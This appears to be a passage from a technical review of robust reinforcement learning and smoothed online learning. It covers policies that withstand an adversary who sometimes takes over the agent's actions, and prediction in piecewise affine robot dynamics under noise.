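This policy does as well as possible against the adversary, but it may still do badly. If a single push is fatal everywhere, no policy survives 100 steps with probability above about 0.003%. A low failure rate also helps less here than against a σ-smooth adversary. If the agent's own choice of action is fatal with probability 10^-6, a σ-smooth adversary with σ = 0.01 can raise this to 10^-4 in one step. An adversary who takes over with probability 0.01 can raise it to about 1%, because they can pick an action the agent would never choose.

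Tessler and colleagues find the robust policy by repeatedly computing the agent's best reply to the current adversary and then improving the adversary by one step. Each repetition multiplies the maximum possible error by the discount factor, so with a factor of 0.99 it takes about 460 repetitions to reduce that maximum a hundredfold. This guarantee requires a finite number of states and exact calculations. Users specify only α, whereas other robust methods need a set of possible models of the environment.

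For simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues replaced the exact calculations with neural networks, so the guarantee no longer applies. They mostly used α = 0.1. In most of the simulations, their policies performed better than ordinary ones when the robot's mass changed and when its actions were randomly replaced. Many also performed better without any disturbance. But random replacements are a milder test than the adversary in the theory. The robust policy did worse than the ordinary one at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

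The full benefit of the takeover model appeared only when the adversary actually took control during training. Where mistakes are irreversible, this training would have to happen in a simulator.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns such a policy with the best possible rates for regret and the amount of experience needed. In experiments, it converged faster than an earlier robust method. Its guarantee is an ordinary regret bound, so it doesn't rule out fatal mistakes while the agent is learning.

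### Noise in control

Robots pose a further problem because their motion changes abruptly when they touch something. Engineers often model this with a piecewise affine system, which divides the possible states into regions with flat boundaries. In each region, the next state is a linear function of the current one, plus a constant.

An adversary can use bisection against a learner that has to predict the next state, by repeatedly placing the state near a boundary that the learner hasn't located exactly. According to *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, this can make the expected regret at least T/2, even with one coordinate and two regions.

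Noise in the state and the controls prevents this. Gaussian noise is directionally smooth, so it rarely leaves the state very close to a given flat boundary, in any number of dimensions. Robot planning software sometimes already adds Gaussian noise to smooth out abrupt changes, and the paper notes that this noise is enough for its theorem to apply.

The learner works in stages. After each one, it fits a new piecewise model to all the data so far, then adjusts the boundaries to keep the regions consistent with those of the previous stage. Its regret is of order T^(1−c) for some constant c > 0, multiplied by a polynomial in the dimension and the other parameters. Under σ-smoothness instead of directional smoothness, the bound would grow exponentially with the dimension.

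The result assumes that the formulas in different regions differ by at least a minimum amount. It also assumes an oracle that finds the best-fitting model. Finding that model is intractable in the worst case, but popular heuristics exist. If the system is also stable in a suitable sense, the learner can also predict the next H states, with regret that grows only polynomially in H. These bounds still allow the total prediction error to grow with T, so if a single wrong prediction could destroy a robot, it would need other protection, such as a mentor.
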